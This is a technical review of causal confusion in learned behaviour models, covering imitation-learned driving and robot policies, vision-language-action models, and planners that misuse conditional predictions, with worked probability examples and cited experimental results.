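# Active data collection for resolving causal confusion in learned behaviour models

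## Behaviour models, planning and causal confusion

Causal confusion is a failure of machine-learned models that act or predict the results of actions. A model trained on recorded behaviour learns to rely on something that accompanied an action in the recordings without causing it, then makes mistakes when the two no longer occur together. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) introduced the name in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, where they also called the problem causal misidentification. They studied imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert, the person or program whose behaviour was recorded. Larger models have not eliminated the problem. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call it a persistent hazard of imitation learning. They write that engineers have either fixed each known instance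 separately or relied on an expert to keep answering queries, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one instance works on another.

### Three kinds of learned model

Causal confusion can affect three kinds of model. An imitated policy maps a situation to an action. A predictor of other agents maps a situation and a plan for one's own vehicle to what other road users will do. Both are behaviour models because they describe how an agent acts. A forward model maps a state and an action to the next state.

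The usual way to train a policy is behaviour cloning, which goes back to Widrow and Smith in 1964. Engineers collect pairs, each containing a history h (what the expert had seen and done so far) and the action a that the expert took next. They then adjust the policy π to maximise the sum of log π(a | h) over all the pairs, as Zhu explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026). This has the form of ordinary supervised learning, and the objective includes neither a reward nor the action's consequences.

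A planner compares candidate actions by using a model of other agents to predict what would follow from each. Many planners forecast the traffic first and then fit a plan around the forecast, as though nobody would react to the ego agent, the vehicle or robot being controlled. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the "frozen robot problem" to this approach, in which the car becomes overcautious or stops at a dense merge that a human driver would manage by edging forward.

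The remedy is to make the forecast depend on the plan. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) did so by feeding the recorded futures of some agents to the model as extra inputs during training. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) needs no special training. It uses SMART, a model that splits every road user's path into short motion tokens and learns to predict the next token from the recorded ones before it, much as a language model predicts words. To predict how others would react to a plan, INTERACT rolls the scene forward with SMART and, after each step, replaces the ego agent's token with the one from the plan. The remaining tokens give the others' reactions. The planner does this once for each driving intent, such as an early or late merge. Mustafa and colleagues sample several possible futures for every candidate trajectory and assess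 its cost and collision risk across them.

A forward model learns from the same recordings as a policy, but it takes the action as input and predicts the next observation, o′. Training maximises the sum of log p(o′ | h, a). An inverse model estimates the action needed to reach a desired state (*World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, 2026). In Madapathi (2026), *Outcome-Aware Agents*, the planner predicts three steps ahead for each candidate action and discards any whose predicted path breaks a safety condition. It then picks the remaining candidate with the best predicted result, or takes no action if none remain.

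Planners therefore need predictions about actions that perhaps nobody took in the situation at hand. Resani and Shi (2026) point out in *Do-JEPA* that a planner has to compare what would happen under different actions, while its model was trained only to predict what happened next in the logs. Policies learned by imitation have a different mismatch, because they are trained on situations the expert got into but deployed in situations that their own actions have produced.

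### The car with the brake light

De Haan and colleagues illustrate causal confusion with a hypothetical example in which two networks of identical design learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A receives images of the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Network B receives the same images with the dashboard masked.

Both networks reach a low training error. On the road, B drives well but A does not, because A has learned to brake only when the light is on. The light is an effect of braking, but A treats it as the cause. A drives worse than B despite having more information, which reveals the failure. The three researchers later reproduced this pattern in simulated control tasks and video games.

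They call the light a nuisance variable, meaning an input that is correlated with the expert's action in the data but does not cause it. Defining "cause" precisely here requires some notation.

### Confounders and the do-operator

A structural causal model lists, for each variable, the rule that fixes its value from its direct causes and some random noise. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, write each rule with the sign ":=" because it is an assignment and runs one way only. If someone forces the left-hand side to a new value, the right-hand side stays as it was. For a simplified driver who brakes exactly when somebody is in the road, with time running in short steps, the rules are:

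- pedestrian(t) := pedestrian(t−1), unless chance brings someone into the road or out of it
- light(t) := brake(t−1)
- brake(t) := pedestrian(t)

The light does not appear on the right-hand side of the braking rule, so it is not a cause of braking. The light and braking are still correlated because of a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlated without either causing the other. Here the confounder is the pedestrian who was in the road a moment ago. That pedestrian made the driver brake, which switched on the light, and is probably still in the road, which makes the driver brake now. De Haan and colleagues define the confounder more broadly, as the whole previous state and action. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), the confounder is the road hazard itself.

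Suppose a camera has recorded 1,000 frames of this driver. The counts are made up.

| Road | Light | Frames | Frames with braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | On | 180 | 180 |
| Pedestrian | Off | 20 | 20 |
| Clear | On | 20 | 0 |
| Clear | Off | 780 | 0 |

In the 20 frames with a pedestrian and no light, the pedestrian has just stepped out and the driver is only now pressing the pedal. In the 20 frames with a light and a clear road, a pedestrian has just left it.

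From the table one can read off how often the driver brakes given the state of the light:

p(brake | light on) = 180 / 200 = 0.90

p(brake | light off) = 20 / 800 = 0.025

Now let a mechanic rewire the bulb so that it stays on whatever the pedal does. Setting a variable from outside in this way is an intervention, written do(light on). In the model it replaces the rule for the light with "light(t) := on" and leaves the other two rules alone. The light no longer carries any news about the road. People still occupy the road in a fifth of the frames, and the driver still brakes for them:

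p(brake | do(light on)) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.20

With do(light off) the sum is the same, 0.20. The gap between 0.90 and 0.20 comes entirely from the weights. Conditioning on the light selects frames in which the road is occupied nine times out of ten, whereas intervening keeps the ordinary mix of occupied and clear roads. Kaddour and colleagues give a similar example, in which the gauge on an espresso machine is an excellent guide to the pressure in the boiler, but breaking the gauge and fixing its needle at zero does not change that pressure.

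### Why the correlation is harmless until the model acts

Suppose the cloned driver has learned the rule brake(t) := light(t). This rule matches the human's braking in 960 of the 1,000 recorded frames. The held-out test frames come from the same driver on the same roads, so the rule should score about 96 per cent on them too. As long as the training and test data match like this, relying on the light does no harm. Kaddour and colleagues even count such reliance as a feature of machine learning, since a learner that ignored a good predictor would waste it.

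When the clone drives, the light comes on when the clone brakes, and the clone brakes when the light is on, so its rule becomes brake(t) := brake(t−1). If the car sets off with the light off, it never brakes, even when a person steps out. In the recordings, the rule failed only in the 20 frames in which a person had just stepped out, an error rate of 2 per cent. The human driver braked in those frames, which turned on the light and made the rule correct again by the next frame, but no one does this when the clone is driving.

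Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets in use. In the brake-light car, the model's own actions produce this shift. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes it formally. Demonstrations reflect the observational distribution P(V), while a deployed imitator with policy π induces the interventional distribution P(V | do(π)), and a hidden confounder can make the two very different. Changes in the environment can also cause distribution shift. In the paper's example, a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze with a compass that the wind disturbs. An imitator may learn that the expert turns right when the compass points east, when in fact a gust blowing towards the east caused both. When the wind changes, the imitator steers the robot into walls.

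Guo and colleagues mention one earlier work that denied there was any causal confusion and attributed the failures to feedback-driven covariate shift, a change in inputs that the policy itself causes. Both accounts describe the same events in the brake-light car example. The feedback account has considerable merit, because choosing the right inputs does not prevent every failure. Tagor and colleagues gave a behaviour-cloned policy only inputs they had selected through causal analysis. It reached 88.9 per cent of the expert's success in a medium-sized maze, but 71.2 per cent in a large one and 30.8 per cent with a humanoid body whose successful runs took more than a thousand steps. Small errors had added up until the policy was in places the expert never visited. Causal confusion is thus one way for a policy to fail under distribution shift, but a policy without it can still drift from the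 expert's behaviour.

### What recorded data leave open

The table of 1,000 frames makes the analysis easier because it has a column for the pedestrian and includes 40 frames in which the road and light do not match. Together, these let an analyst see, without manipulating the light, that it makes no difference once the state of the road is fixed.

Without the 40 frames, which a slower camera might well have missed, the remaining 960 fit "brake for pedestrians", "brake when the light is on" and "brake when both are present" equally well. Another million frames like these would not distinguish the three rules. If the pedestrian column is missing instead, the analyst can see that the light predicts braking, but not whether it prompts the driver to brake or merely shares a cause with the braking.

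*Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) illustrates the general problem with an example in which students who spend little time on their problem sets get the best grades. No number of such records can show whether working less would improve grades. Answering that requires outside knowledge of which explanations are plausible, or a different kind of data. Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for almost all structural causal models, observational data underdetermine the effects of interventions, a result that *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) restates.

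De Haan and colleagues also found that a standard statistical test failed on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley. The test counts an input as a cause of the action if it provides information about the action beyond what the previous state and action provide. On their own, the two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the nuisance variable carried 0.654. Once the previous state and action were accounted for, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits, so the test would have rejected all three inputs, including the true causes. This happened because the current state in the simulation follows exactly from the previous state and action, and so adds no information beyond them.

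Recorded data are sometimes enough, though. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, give two requirements for a forward model. Nothing unrecorded may influence both the choice of action and the outcome, and the recordings must cover the actions the planner will evaluate. Madapathi notes that, given enough such data, an ordinary forward model learns to predict the effects of interventions correctly without any causal machinery. Traffic recordings can easily violate the first requirement. According to *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026), the recorded action must carry no information about the world beyond the recorded history, and this fails when a driver brakes for something outside the camera's view. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes a problem caused by poor coverage, in which a forward model trained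 on one policy's behaviour can stop using the action it receives and predict what that policy usually brings about.

An intervention supplies the missing frames. If someone switches the light on while the road is clear and the driver does not brake, a few trials are enough to refute the rule "brake when the light is on". De Haan and colleagues prove a matching result that, under mild assumptions, a learner that predicts the expert's action correctly for every deliberate setting of the inputs must have identified the true causes. Correct predictions on observational data, recorded while the system runs as usual, do not guarantee this. However, interventional data, recorded after someone has deliberately set a variable, take time and can be dangerous to collect, for example when a person must step in front of the car.

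Because of that cost, an engineer working on the brake-light car would first find the source of the misleading correlation, and then check that the trained policy depends on the light. The best check is a closed-loop test, in which the model's own actions determine what it sees next. If the policy fails, the engineer would write down the hypothesis set, which contains the causal explanations that the existing data leave open. The engineer can then choose the query or experiment with the largest expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about those explanations, measured in bits. The engineer would then collect the data, retrain the model on them, and drive the car again with the dashboard in view.

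## Why an imitated policy can depend on the wrong inputs

The brake light is an easy case because the engineer clearly should have masked it. In most real policies, the engineer added the misleading input for a good reason. It may be a second camera frame, a speed reading, or the action another model proposes. Deleting it often removes useful information, so it helps to know where the correlation came from and which data would break it.

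### Traces of past actions

A single camera frame does not show how fast the car ahead is moving, so engineers often give a policy several recent frames. Those frames also show what the expert was doing a moment ago, and the policy can learn to repeat that action instead of responding to the road. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*.

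One example is a car that waits at a red light and then drives off. If 0 is braking and 1 is throttle, the expert's actions are 0, 0, …, 0, 1, 1, …, 1. A policy that repeats the expert's previous action is wrong only once, when the light turns green, which is an error rate of about 0.33% in a recording of 300 time steps. But when the policy drives the car, the previous action is its own, so once it brakes it keeps braking forever.

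The causal graph is the same as for the brake-light car, except that the traffic light replaces the pedestrian and the motion between the last two frames replaces the dashboard light. That motion predicts the next action almost perfectly but does not cause it.

Wen and colleagues expect a learner to copy past actions when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the learner can recover the earlier ones from its inputs. They tested this on six simulated robots, hiding the velocities and giving each clone its last two observations. To measure copying, they trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. On all six robots, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For the one-legged Hopper, the network's squared error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. A two-legged walker fell over because it failed to bend its right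 knee in time, and some simulated cheetahs never left their resting position.

Removing the history does not solve this, because the policy needs it to work out velocities. The walker earned a reward of 363 with one observation and 592 with two, while the expert earned 2,428. Wen and colleagues trained the policy against a second network, which predicts the previous action from the policy's internal features. The second network also receives the current action, so training removes only the information about the past that the current action does not already provide. Together with a general penalty on the information in those features, this raised the walker's reward to 1,296. A policy trained with 1,000 answers from the expert in situations the learner had reached earned 2,170.

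Error on recorded data can be a poor guide to how well a policy performs. In Hopper, the policy using the second network alone had about ten times the ordinary clone's error on held-out actions, yet it scored 683 against the clone's 293. de Haan and colleagues reproduce a similar result from driving in a video game. A policy that received the car's past path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without it, but had about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

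Speed can mislead a policy in the same way. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained a policy in the CARLA driving simulator on one image, a navigation command and the car's speed. In the recordings, a car with zero speed is nearly always waiting for something and will still be stopped in the next frame. A red light, for example, causes the driver to stay off the throttle, which keeps the speed at zero. The policy learns that a stopped car stays stopped, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem. Unlike the dashboard light, speed also affects what a driver does, since drivers ease off when they are going too fast. Sorting the inputs into causes and nuisance variables would therefore keep speed as an input.

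More recordings made the problem worse. On empty streets in an unfamiliar town and weather, the policy trained on 10 hours of driving completed 90.67 per cent of its trips, while the one trained on 100 hours completed 55.33 per cent. The share of trips that ran out of time rose from 4 to 42 per cent. In the training town the two policies performed almost equally well, at 97.33 and 96.33 per cent, so testing only there would not have revealed the drop.

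Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by making the network also predict the car's speed from the image, which encourages it to use visual cues such as a clear road. With 10 hours of data, this raised success on the unfamiliar empty streets from 66 to 90 per cent, though some cars still got stuck. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a similar outcome after training a network to decide explicitly whether to stop or go. It adds that moving traffic can free a stalled car, because another vehicle's movement changes the policy's input.

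### Rare cases and easy features

Copying the past action would score worse than following the traffic light if the recordings contained as many departures as waits. Codevilla and colleagues note that ordinary driving is mostly a few simple behaviours, plus a long tail of reactions to rare events. Another hour of recording therefore adds mostly more of the common behaviours. In the causal graph, the light still causes both the past and the present action, but frames in which the past action doesn't match the light are so rare that a rule based on either one scores almost equally well.

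When two rules are nearly tied, the training procedure picks between them. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much that change would reduce the error, which favours inputs that vary a lot. Suppose the correct output is u, the true cause, and that a nuisance variable v always equals 3u in the recordings. A linear model starts with both weights at zero. Every training step then raises the weight on v three times as much as the weight on u, and training ends at

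0.1 × u + 0.3 × v = 0.1u + 0.9u = u

The training error is zero, but nine-tenths of the output comes from v. If v drops to zero during deployment, the output falls to a tenth of what it should be. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about robot data in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, and add that neural networks tend to learn simpler patterns first.

Chance also affects what a policy learns. Codevilla and colleagues trained two networks on the same 10 hours of driving, changing only the random seed. One was prone to hitting the car in front, and the other often stopped when there was no threat. Re-sampling can give the rare frames more weight, but it cannot add a combination that nobody recorded.

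### Robots that follow the camera or the scene

Many recent robot policies, called vision-language-action models (VLAs), take a written instruction as well as camera images. Several were trained on Open X-Embodiment, which pools more than a million recorded episodes from datasets that different teams collected separately. Each team had its own cameras, furniture and tasks. An episode's source dataset is therefore a confounder, because it determines both the viewpoint and the task. The task determines the motion, so the viewpoint predicts the motion without causing it.

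Xing and colleagues work out how strong this correlation is for two equally large datasets that share no tasks and no viewpoints. On a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (each determines the other), it is

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropy, in bits, of the tasks and of the viewpoints within each dataset. With one task and one viewpoint per dataset, C is 0 and the correlation is 1. If each team records four tasks from four viewpoints in every combination, all equally often, each of the four entropies is 2 bits. C is then 8 and the correlation falls to a third.

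The same problem appeared on a real arm running π0, a VLA fine-tuned on one task filmed from camera A and another filmed from camera B. When asked for the second task through camera A, the arm did the first. Success on such mismatched pairs was 0.2. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras, raised success to 0.75 with no sign of the shortcut, even though the missing combinations themselves were never recorded. Computer-generated views from the other camera helped less, giving 0.55. More variety can also reduce success. In simulation, going from 2 viewpoints to 10 while giving each task its own viewpoint cut a smaller model's success on new combinations to zero.

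A whole scene can give the task away just as a viewpoint can. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this with an inequality for the instruction ℓ, the action a and the image v:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is the information the instruction and the action share once the image is known. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction given the image. If every picture of a cabinet comes with "open the cabinet", the right side is zero, and a policy cannot learn from the recordings what the instruction does. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks, a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6 per cent of trials, against 47.8 per cent for one trained with them. On a part of the LIBERO robot benchmark where the same scene is used for several tasks, the success rate was 9.8 per cent without instructions and 97.4 per cent with them.

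These results show that a policy could do without the instructions, but not that a policy with access to them ignores them. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested the second claim by giving trained VLAs a new, feasible instruction in a familiar LIBERO scene. π0.5, a successor to π0, carried out the new instruction 13.2 per cent of the time and the scene's old training task 60.9 per cent of the time. For OpenVLA-OFT the figures were 0.4 and 78.6 per cent. In one set of scenes, removing the old task's object doubled average success across three models, from 20 to 40 per cent, so the models could do more of the new tasks than their scores had suggested. Fang and colleagues also amplified the difference between each model's action and that of a policy that sees only the image, which raised π0.5's success to 21.7 per cent.

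Some VLAs do respond to the instruction, but in the wrong way. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six VLAs for a different object in a familiar scene. Three went to the location of the scene's old task. π0 and a variant of it went to where the requested object had stood in training, as π0.5 usually did. Zhang's and Fang's results for π0.5 do not fully agree, perhaps because they used different scenes and measures. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) similarly describes policies in which the word "red" triggers a learned downward movement even when the red object is at the top.

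When Zhang and colleagues moved the requested object but kept the instruction, π0.5 reached the object in 42 of 200 episodes, or 29 by a stricter count. They then blocked connections inside the model and used the stricter count to measure the effect. Blocking the connection from the instruction to the image features cut the count to 0, while blocking the direct connection from the instruction to the action features raised it to 64. With the direct connection blocked, the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes in the original scenes, so that connection was hardly necessary there. The instruction can't simply be dropped, because it is a true cause of the right action as well as the trigger for the shortcut. Strengthening the path through the image features and weakening the direct one raised task success on moved objects from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent without retraining.

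Failures under a moved camera are harder to interpret, because a policy that turns pixels into arm movements may never have learned the geometry, whether or not it ties a viewpoint to a task. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 93.3 per cent of trials with changed backgrounds but 56.4 per cent with changed cameras. The weakness persists in newer models. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent success over all changes but 60.9 per cent for changed cameras. Suitable data can help a great deal. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a policy trained with one camera position succeeded in 16.8 per cent of trials with changed cameras. Training on the same robot states re-rendered from other viewpoints raised this to 79.8 per cent, and adding a reward for consistent actions across the views raised it to 87.2 per cent.

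### A shortcut built into the label

Guo and colleagues describe a shortcut that comes from how engineers define the training target. A large base model with fixed weights controls a robot. At each step it proposes an action b, and a small module adds a correction Δ. When the robot is about to fail, a human operator takes over and performs an action h instead. The natural training label for the module is the difference h − b, and it also seems natural to give the module b as an input, along with the images and joint positions, x.

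The scene causes both the operator's action and the base model's proposal. The proposal does not cause the operator's action, because the robot never executes it during a takeover. The proposal enters the label only through the subtraction.

The theorem concerns a module that can represent any function of b and x. Training it to output h − b is then equivalent to training a new policy f(b, x) to output h, which is plain behaviour cloning of the operator. For the proof, take any module Δ and define f(b, x) = b + Δ(b, x). On every training example,

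Δ(b, x) − (h − b) = b + Δ(b, x) − h = f(b, x) − h

The two errors are identical, so any loss computed from them is identical too. Each Δ corresponds to exactly one f, and the module can represent Δ = f − b because b is among its inputs. The two training problems therefore have the same minimum, and a solution to one converts directly into a solution to the other.

Guo and colleagues expect the clone to fail for a practical reason, not because the theorem proves it must. A small module has to learn the operator's whole action from a handful of takeovers, in the situations where the much larger base model failed. More takeovers would help, as with any clone, but the module would still have to learn the whole action rather than a small correction. The equivalence also holds only for losses that depend on the error alone, and Guo and colleagues train with an added penalty on large corrections,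 which favours staying close to the base model. The case against feeding in b therefore rests partly on experiment.

The remedy is to leave b out and give the module only the size of the base model's proposed step. The method also adjusts the labels, taking the path from the operator but the step length from the base model, because operators slow down for fine work. In a simulated task of placing a thermal pad, the base model alone succeeded 57.5 per cent of the time and the full method 95.0 per cent. Adding b back reduced success to 40.0 per cent, below the base model alone. The gripper often hovered over the target, moving slightly back and forth until time ran out.

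On a real robot that had to push three kinds of plug into a power strip, two hours of human takeovers raised the success rate from 10.0 to 53.3 per cent (3 to 16 of 30 trials). Retraining the whole base model on the same data gave 20.0 per cent. This experiment tests the complete method, so the thermal-pad comparison is better evidence about the input. The base model computes b from the same images and joint positions, so a large enough module might learn to reconstruct b within a single task. The remedy may therefore work partly because the module is small.

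### The covariate-shift objection

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue that many failures labelled as causal confusion actually come from feedback-driven covariate shift, in which the policy's own mistakes change its inputs.

Spencer and colleagues object that de Haan and colleagues' supposed confounder, the previous state and action, is fully recorded. If nothing relevant is hidden, then p(a | do(s)) = p(a | s), so the expert acts the same way in state s however s came about. With unlimited data covering every state, ordinary cloning learns the expert's policy correctly. Failures must then come from limited data or from a model that cannot represent that policy. Spencer and colleagues accept, however, that a hidden confounder would cause failure even with unlimited data.

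They support this with experiments in which plain cloning from 25 demonstrations came close to the expert on most standard control tasks. For example, a simulated walker trained this way scored 5,349, compared with the expert's 5,496. They also repeated experiments in which de Haan and colleagues had reported that cloning performed weakly, and got reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different models.

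Their diagnosis leads to three regimes, each of which needs different data. Let ε be the policy's error rate in situations the expert visited and T the number of steps in a run.

- **Easy.** The learner's model can represent the expert's policy exactly. More ordinary demonstrations and a flexible model can bring ε down to zero.
- **Goldilocks.** The model cannot represent the expert's policy, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally, so the learner is at most C times as likely as the expert to be in any state. Plain cloning can then make up to about TCε mistakes. A simulator can show where the policy goes, and giving more weight to recorded frames from those states brings the bound down to about Tε without new answers from the expert.
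- **Hard.** The model cannot represent the expert's policy, and the learner reaches states that the expert never visited. Mistakes can grow to T²ε, and only the expert's answers in those new states can bring the bound back to the order of Tε.

For a run of 100 steps with an error rate of 0.001 and C = 5, the bounds are 0.5 mistakes for plain cloning in the Goldilocks regime, 10 in the hard regime, and 0.1 where the remedy works.

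The argument about recorded confounders depends heavily on the data covering every state. The 960 brake-light frames without a mismatch have no hidden confounders, but none of them shows a pedestrian with the light off. The equality p(a | do(s)) = p(a | s) doesn't help with that state, because the data give no estimate of the right-hand side. De Haan and colleagues treat any change in the inputs as an intervention on them, and a policy that relies only on true causes can remain correct in a state missing from the data.

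The advice for the easy regime is to collect more ordinary data, but doing so made Codevilla's car worse in the unfamiliar town. Spencer and colleagues could fairly reply that this car was never in the easy regime, because its expert had access to the simulator's full state and the policy saw only a single image. The copycat results also fit their account, and it clearly matters when the learner lacks information that the expert had. With velocities hidden, Wen's cloned walker earned 24 per cent of its expert's reward, while the clone in Spencer's fully observed version earned 97 per cent.

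The robot results are harder to explain by feedback. Fang and colleagues created a covariate shift by changing the instruction before the policy had acted, so feedback did not cause it. Giving more weight to old frames cannot correct the shift if no demonstration pairs the scene with the new instruction.

The causal diagnosis also has the practical advantage of identifying which input to vary. Spencer and colleagues grant that the targeted queries of de Haan and colleagues can need far fewer expert answers than DAgger, the standard method, in which the expert labels the states the learner visits. It is probably best to use both accounts, the causal one to choose which combinations of inputs to record and the feedback one to decide where the policy will need them.

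The table below matches each source to a remedy. The suggestions to record more departures and move objects around follow from the causal structure, but the experiments above did not test them directly.

| Source of the failure | Data that would remove it | Change of inputs or training |
|---|---|---|
| Recent frames reveal the expert's last action | Expert's answers in states the policy reaches | Remove information about the last action that the current one does not share |
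| A stopped car nearly always stays stopped | Many departures from a standstill, in varied places | Predict speed from the image |
| Cause and correlate rarely disagree | Deliberate recordings of the cases where they do | Give existing rare cases more weight |
| Each viewpoint goes with one task | A shared task filmed from every viewpoint, or re-rendered views | None needed if the data are available |
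| The scene gives away the instruction | Several tasks in each scene | Amplify the effect of the instruction |
| The instruction triggers a move to an old location | The same request with the object in different places | Weaken the direct path from instruction to action |
| The label contains the base model's action | More takeovers alone do not restore the correction task | Drop that action from the inputs and keep its step size |
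| Small errors lead to states the expert never visited | Expert's answers in those states | A more flexible model reduces the initial errors |

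## Why a planner can be misled by its own predictions

Causal confusion can affect a planner even though it does not copy an expert's actions, because its model learned from people who had reasons for what they did. A driver who pulls out in front of another car has usually seen that car slow down, so in the recordings pulling out is evidence that the other car is slowing. When the planner evaluates "pull out" as a candidate action, the model may therefore predict that the other car will slow, even though the planner has not detected any slowing. This error arises because the planner imposes the action, while the model's prediction is based on drivers who chose it after looking at the road.

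### The box with the prize

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) reduces this error to a game with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog. Let Θ be the number of the box with the prize, A the box the player opens, and O its content, +1 for the prize and −1 for the frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows Θ always opens the box with the prize, and a model learns from recordings of the expert's games that show A and O but not Θ.

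As a predictor of the expert, the model works perfectly. Before the expert moves, each box has probability ½. Once the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives the location of the prize:

P(Θ=1 | A=1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

P(O=+1 | A=1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

Now a program uses the same model to play. Θ is hidden from the program too, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it then conditions on A=1 as before, it predicts the prize with probability 1. It would have made the same prediction after picking box 2.

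The right calculation treats the choice as an intervention. The expert's rule was A := Θ, and the program has replaced it with A := 1. Under the new rule, the probability of opening box 1 is the same wherever the prize is, so the choice carries no information about Θ:

P(Θ=1 | do(A=1)) = P(Θ=1) = ½

P(O=+1 | do(A=1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

Ortega and colleagues call this mistake self-delusion. The planner chooses an action without the information the expert had, then treats that action as though the expert had chosen it. The error occurs even though the learned distribution is correct.

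The recordings alone can't show that ½ is the right answer. They would look the same if opening a box caused the prize to appear in it, and in that case do(A=1) would be certain to yield the prize. Choosing between the two calculations requires knowing whether the prize was in place before the expert chose.

### Repeated choices and chosen goals

In the two-box game, a frog would expose the mistake at once. When outcomes are noisy, the mistake can last. After an action a and an outcome o, the two ways of updating the probability of Θ are

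conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

With the extra factor P(a | θ), the program counts its own choice as evidence. In a made-up example, a slot machine has five arms, one of which pays best, and an expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. A program that imitates this expert starts with a probability of 0.2 that any given arm is best. If it happens to pull arm 3, conditioning on that choice raises the probability that arm 3 is best to 0.6, even before the program counts any winnings. A second pull raises it to 0.9, and each pull makes the program more likely to pull arm 3 again.

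*Shaking the foundations* shows three runs of 20 rounds for each way of updating, with arm 1 as the best arm. With conditioning, one run pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although it paid out only five times. Another run settled on arm 2, and the third found arm 1. With intervening, all three runs tried several arms and were mostly pulling arm 1 by the end. Three runs are only an illustration, but they match the calculation. The intervening program uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for such problems. It picks an arm at random according to the current probabilities that each arm is the best, then acts as the expert would if that pick were right.

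Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to goal-conditioned planning, in which a program fixes a desired outcome g and samples its action from P(A | G=g). Choosing the goal is an action, so conditioning on it can give false information about Θ. For example, the fastest recorded trips may have been mainly on empty roads. A planner that conditions on a fast trip without seeing the traffic will then sample actions suited to an empty road.

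### Two cars at a crossing

*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) makes the same argument about traffic. It examines conditional behaviour prediction, in which a model is trained with one vehicle's recorded future as an input and later receives the planner's own plan in its place. The paper argues that the planner needs an interventional prediction of the paths others would take if the plan were imposed.

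In the example, two cars are each 15 m from the point where their paths cross. A human drives one at 8 m/s, and the other is a robot car travelling at 5 m/s. The intelligent driver model, a standard formula for driver behaviour, controls the human's car, with random variation in its acceleration. The car that would reach the crossing first at its current speed has right of way. At the start this is the human's car, which would take 1.9 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for the robot. The robot plans to accelerate at 5 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s.

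The plan is dangerous because, if the human keeps to 8 m/s, the robot does not gain right of way until 0.75 seconds have passed, when the human is 9 m from the crossing. The human would then have to brake at about 3.6 m/s² to stop in time, more than twice the driver model's comfortable braking rate of 1.5 m/s². If neither car gives way, they reach the crossing about an eighth of a second apart.

Tang and colleagues compared the two predictions using 10,000 simulated runs. Under the conditional distribution, the human always yields and the cars never collide. When the robot carries out the plan, the human sometimes drives on, and the cars can collide. The humans who yield also start braking much later than the conditional distribution predicts.

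The two graphs behind these predictions differ only in a few arrows. In the graph for recorded traffic, each car's state at one time step affects both cars' states at the next, because both drivers react. In the graph for the intervention, the arrows into the robot's states are gone, since the robot follows its plan whatever the human does. Let h and r be the two cars' paths, with both starting states known. The graphs then give

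p(h | r) ∝ ∏ p(h(t) | h(t−1), r(t−1)) × ∏ p(r(t) | h(t−1), r(t−1))

p(h | do(r)) = ∏ p(h(t) | h(t−1), r(t−1))

Intervening on a variable removes the factors that give its probability, a rule that Kaddour and colleagues list as truncated factorisation. When the variable is the robot's plan, the product of these factors is the probability that a human in the robot's seat would have driven this way, given what the other car was doing. Conditioning keeps these factors. A driver without right of way rarely accelerates hard towards a crossing unless the other car is already slowing, so conditioning on such a plan gives nearly all the weight to runs in which the other car slows early, which are the safe ones. Tang and colleagues describe the conditional prediction as the behaviour of a driver who knows the robot's plan in advance.

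### Why recorded traffic favours the wrong model

Researchers usually rank prediction models by their accuracy on held-out recordings, and the conditional model should rank highest on that measure. Suppose there are 1,000 recorded encounters (again with made-up counts) in which a driver reaches a crossing without right of way. In 300 of them, the other car slows early, before the driver has done anything. The driver goes ahead in 270 of those 300 and in 35 of the other 700. The other car therefore slowed early in 89 per cent of the 305 encounters in which the driver went ahead. If a planner always goes ahead, the other car will slow early in 30 per cent of encounters.

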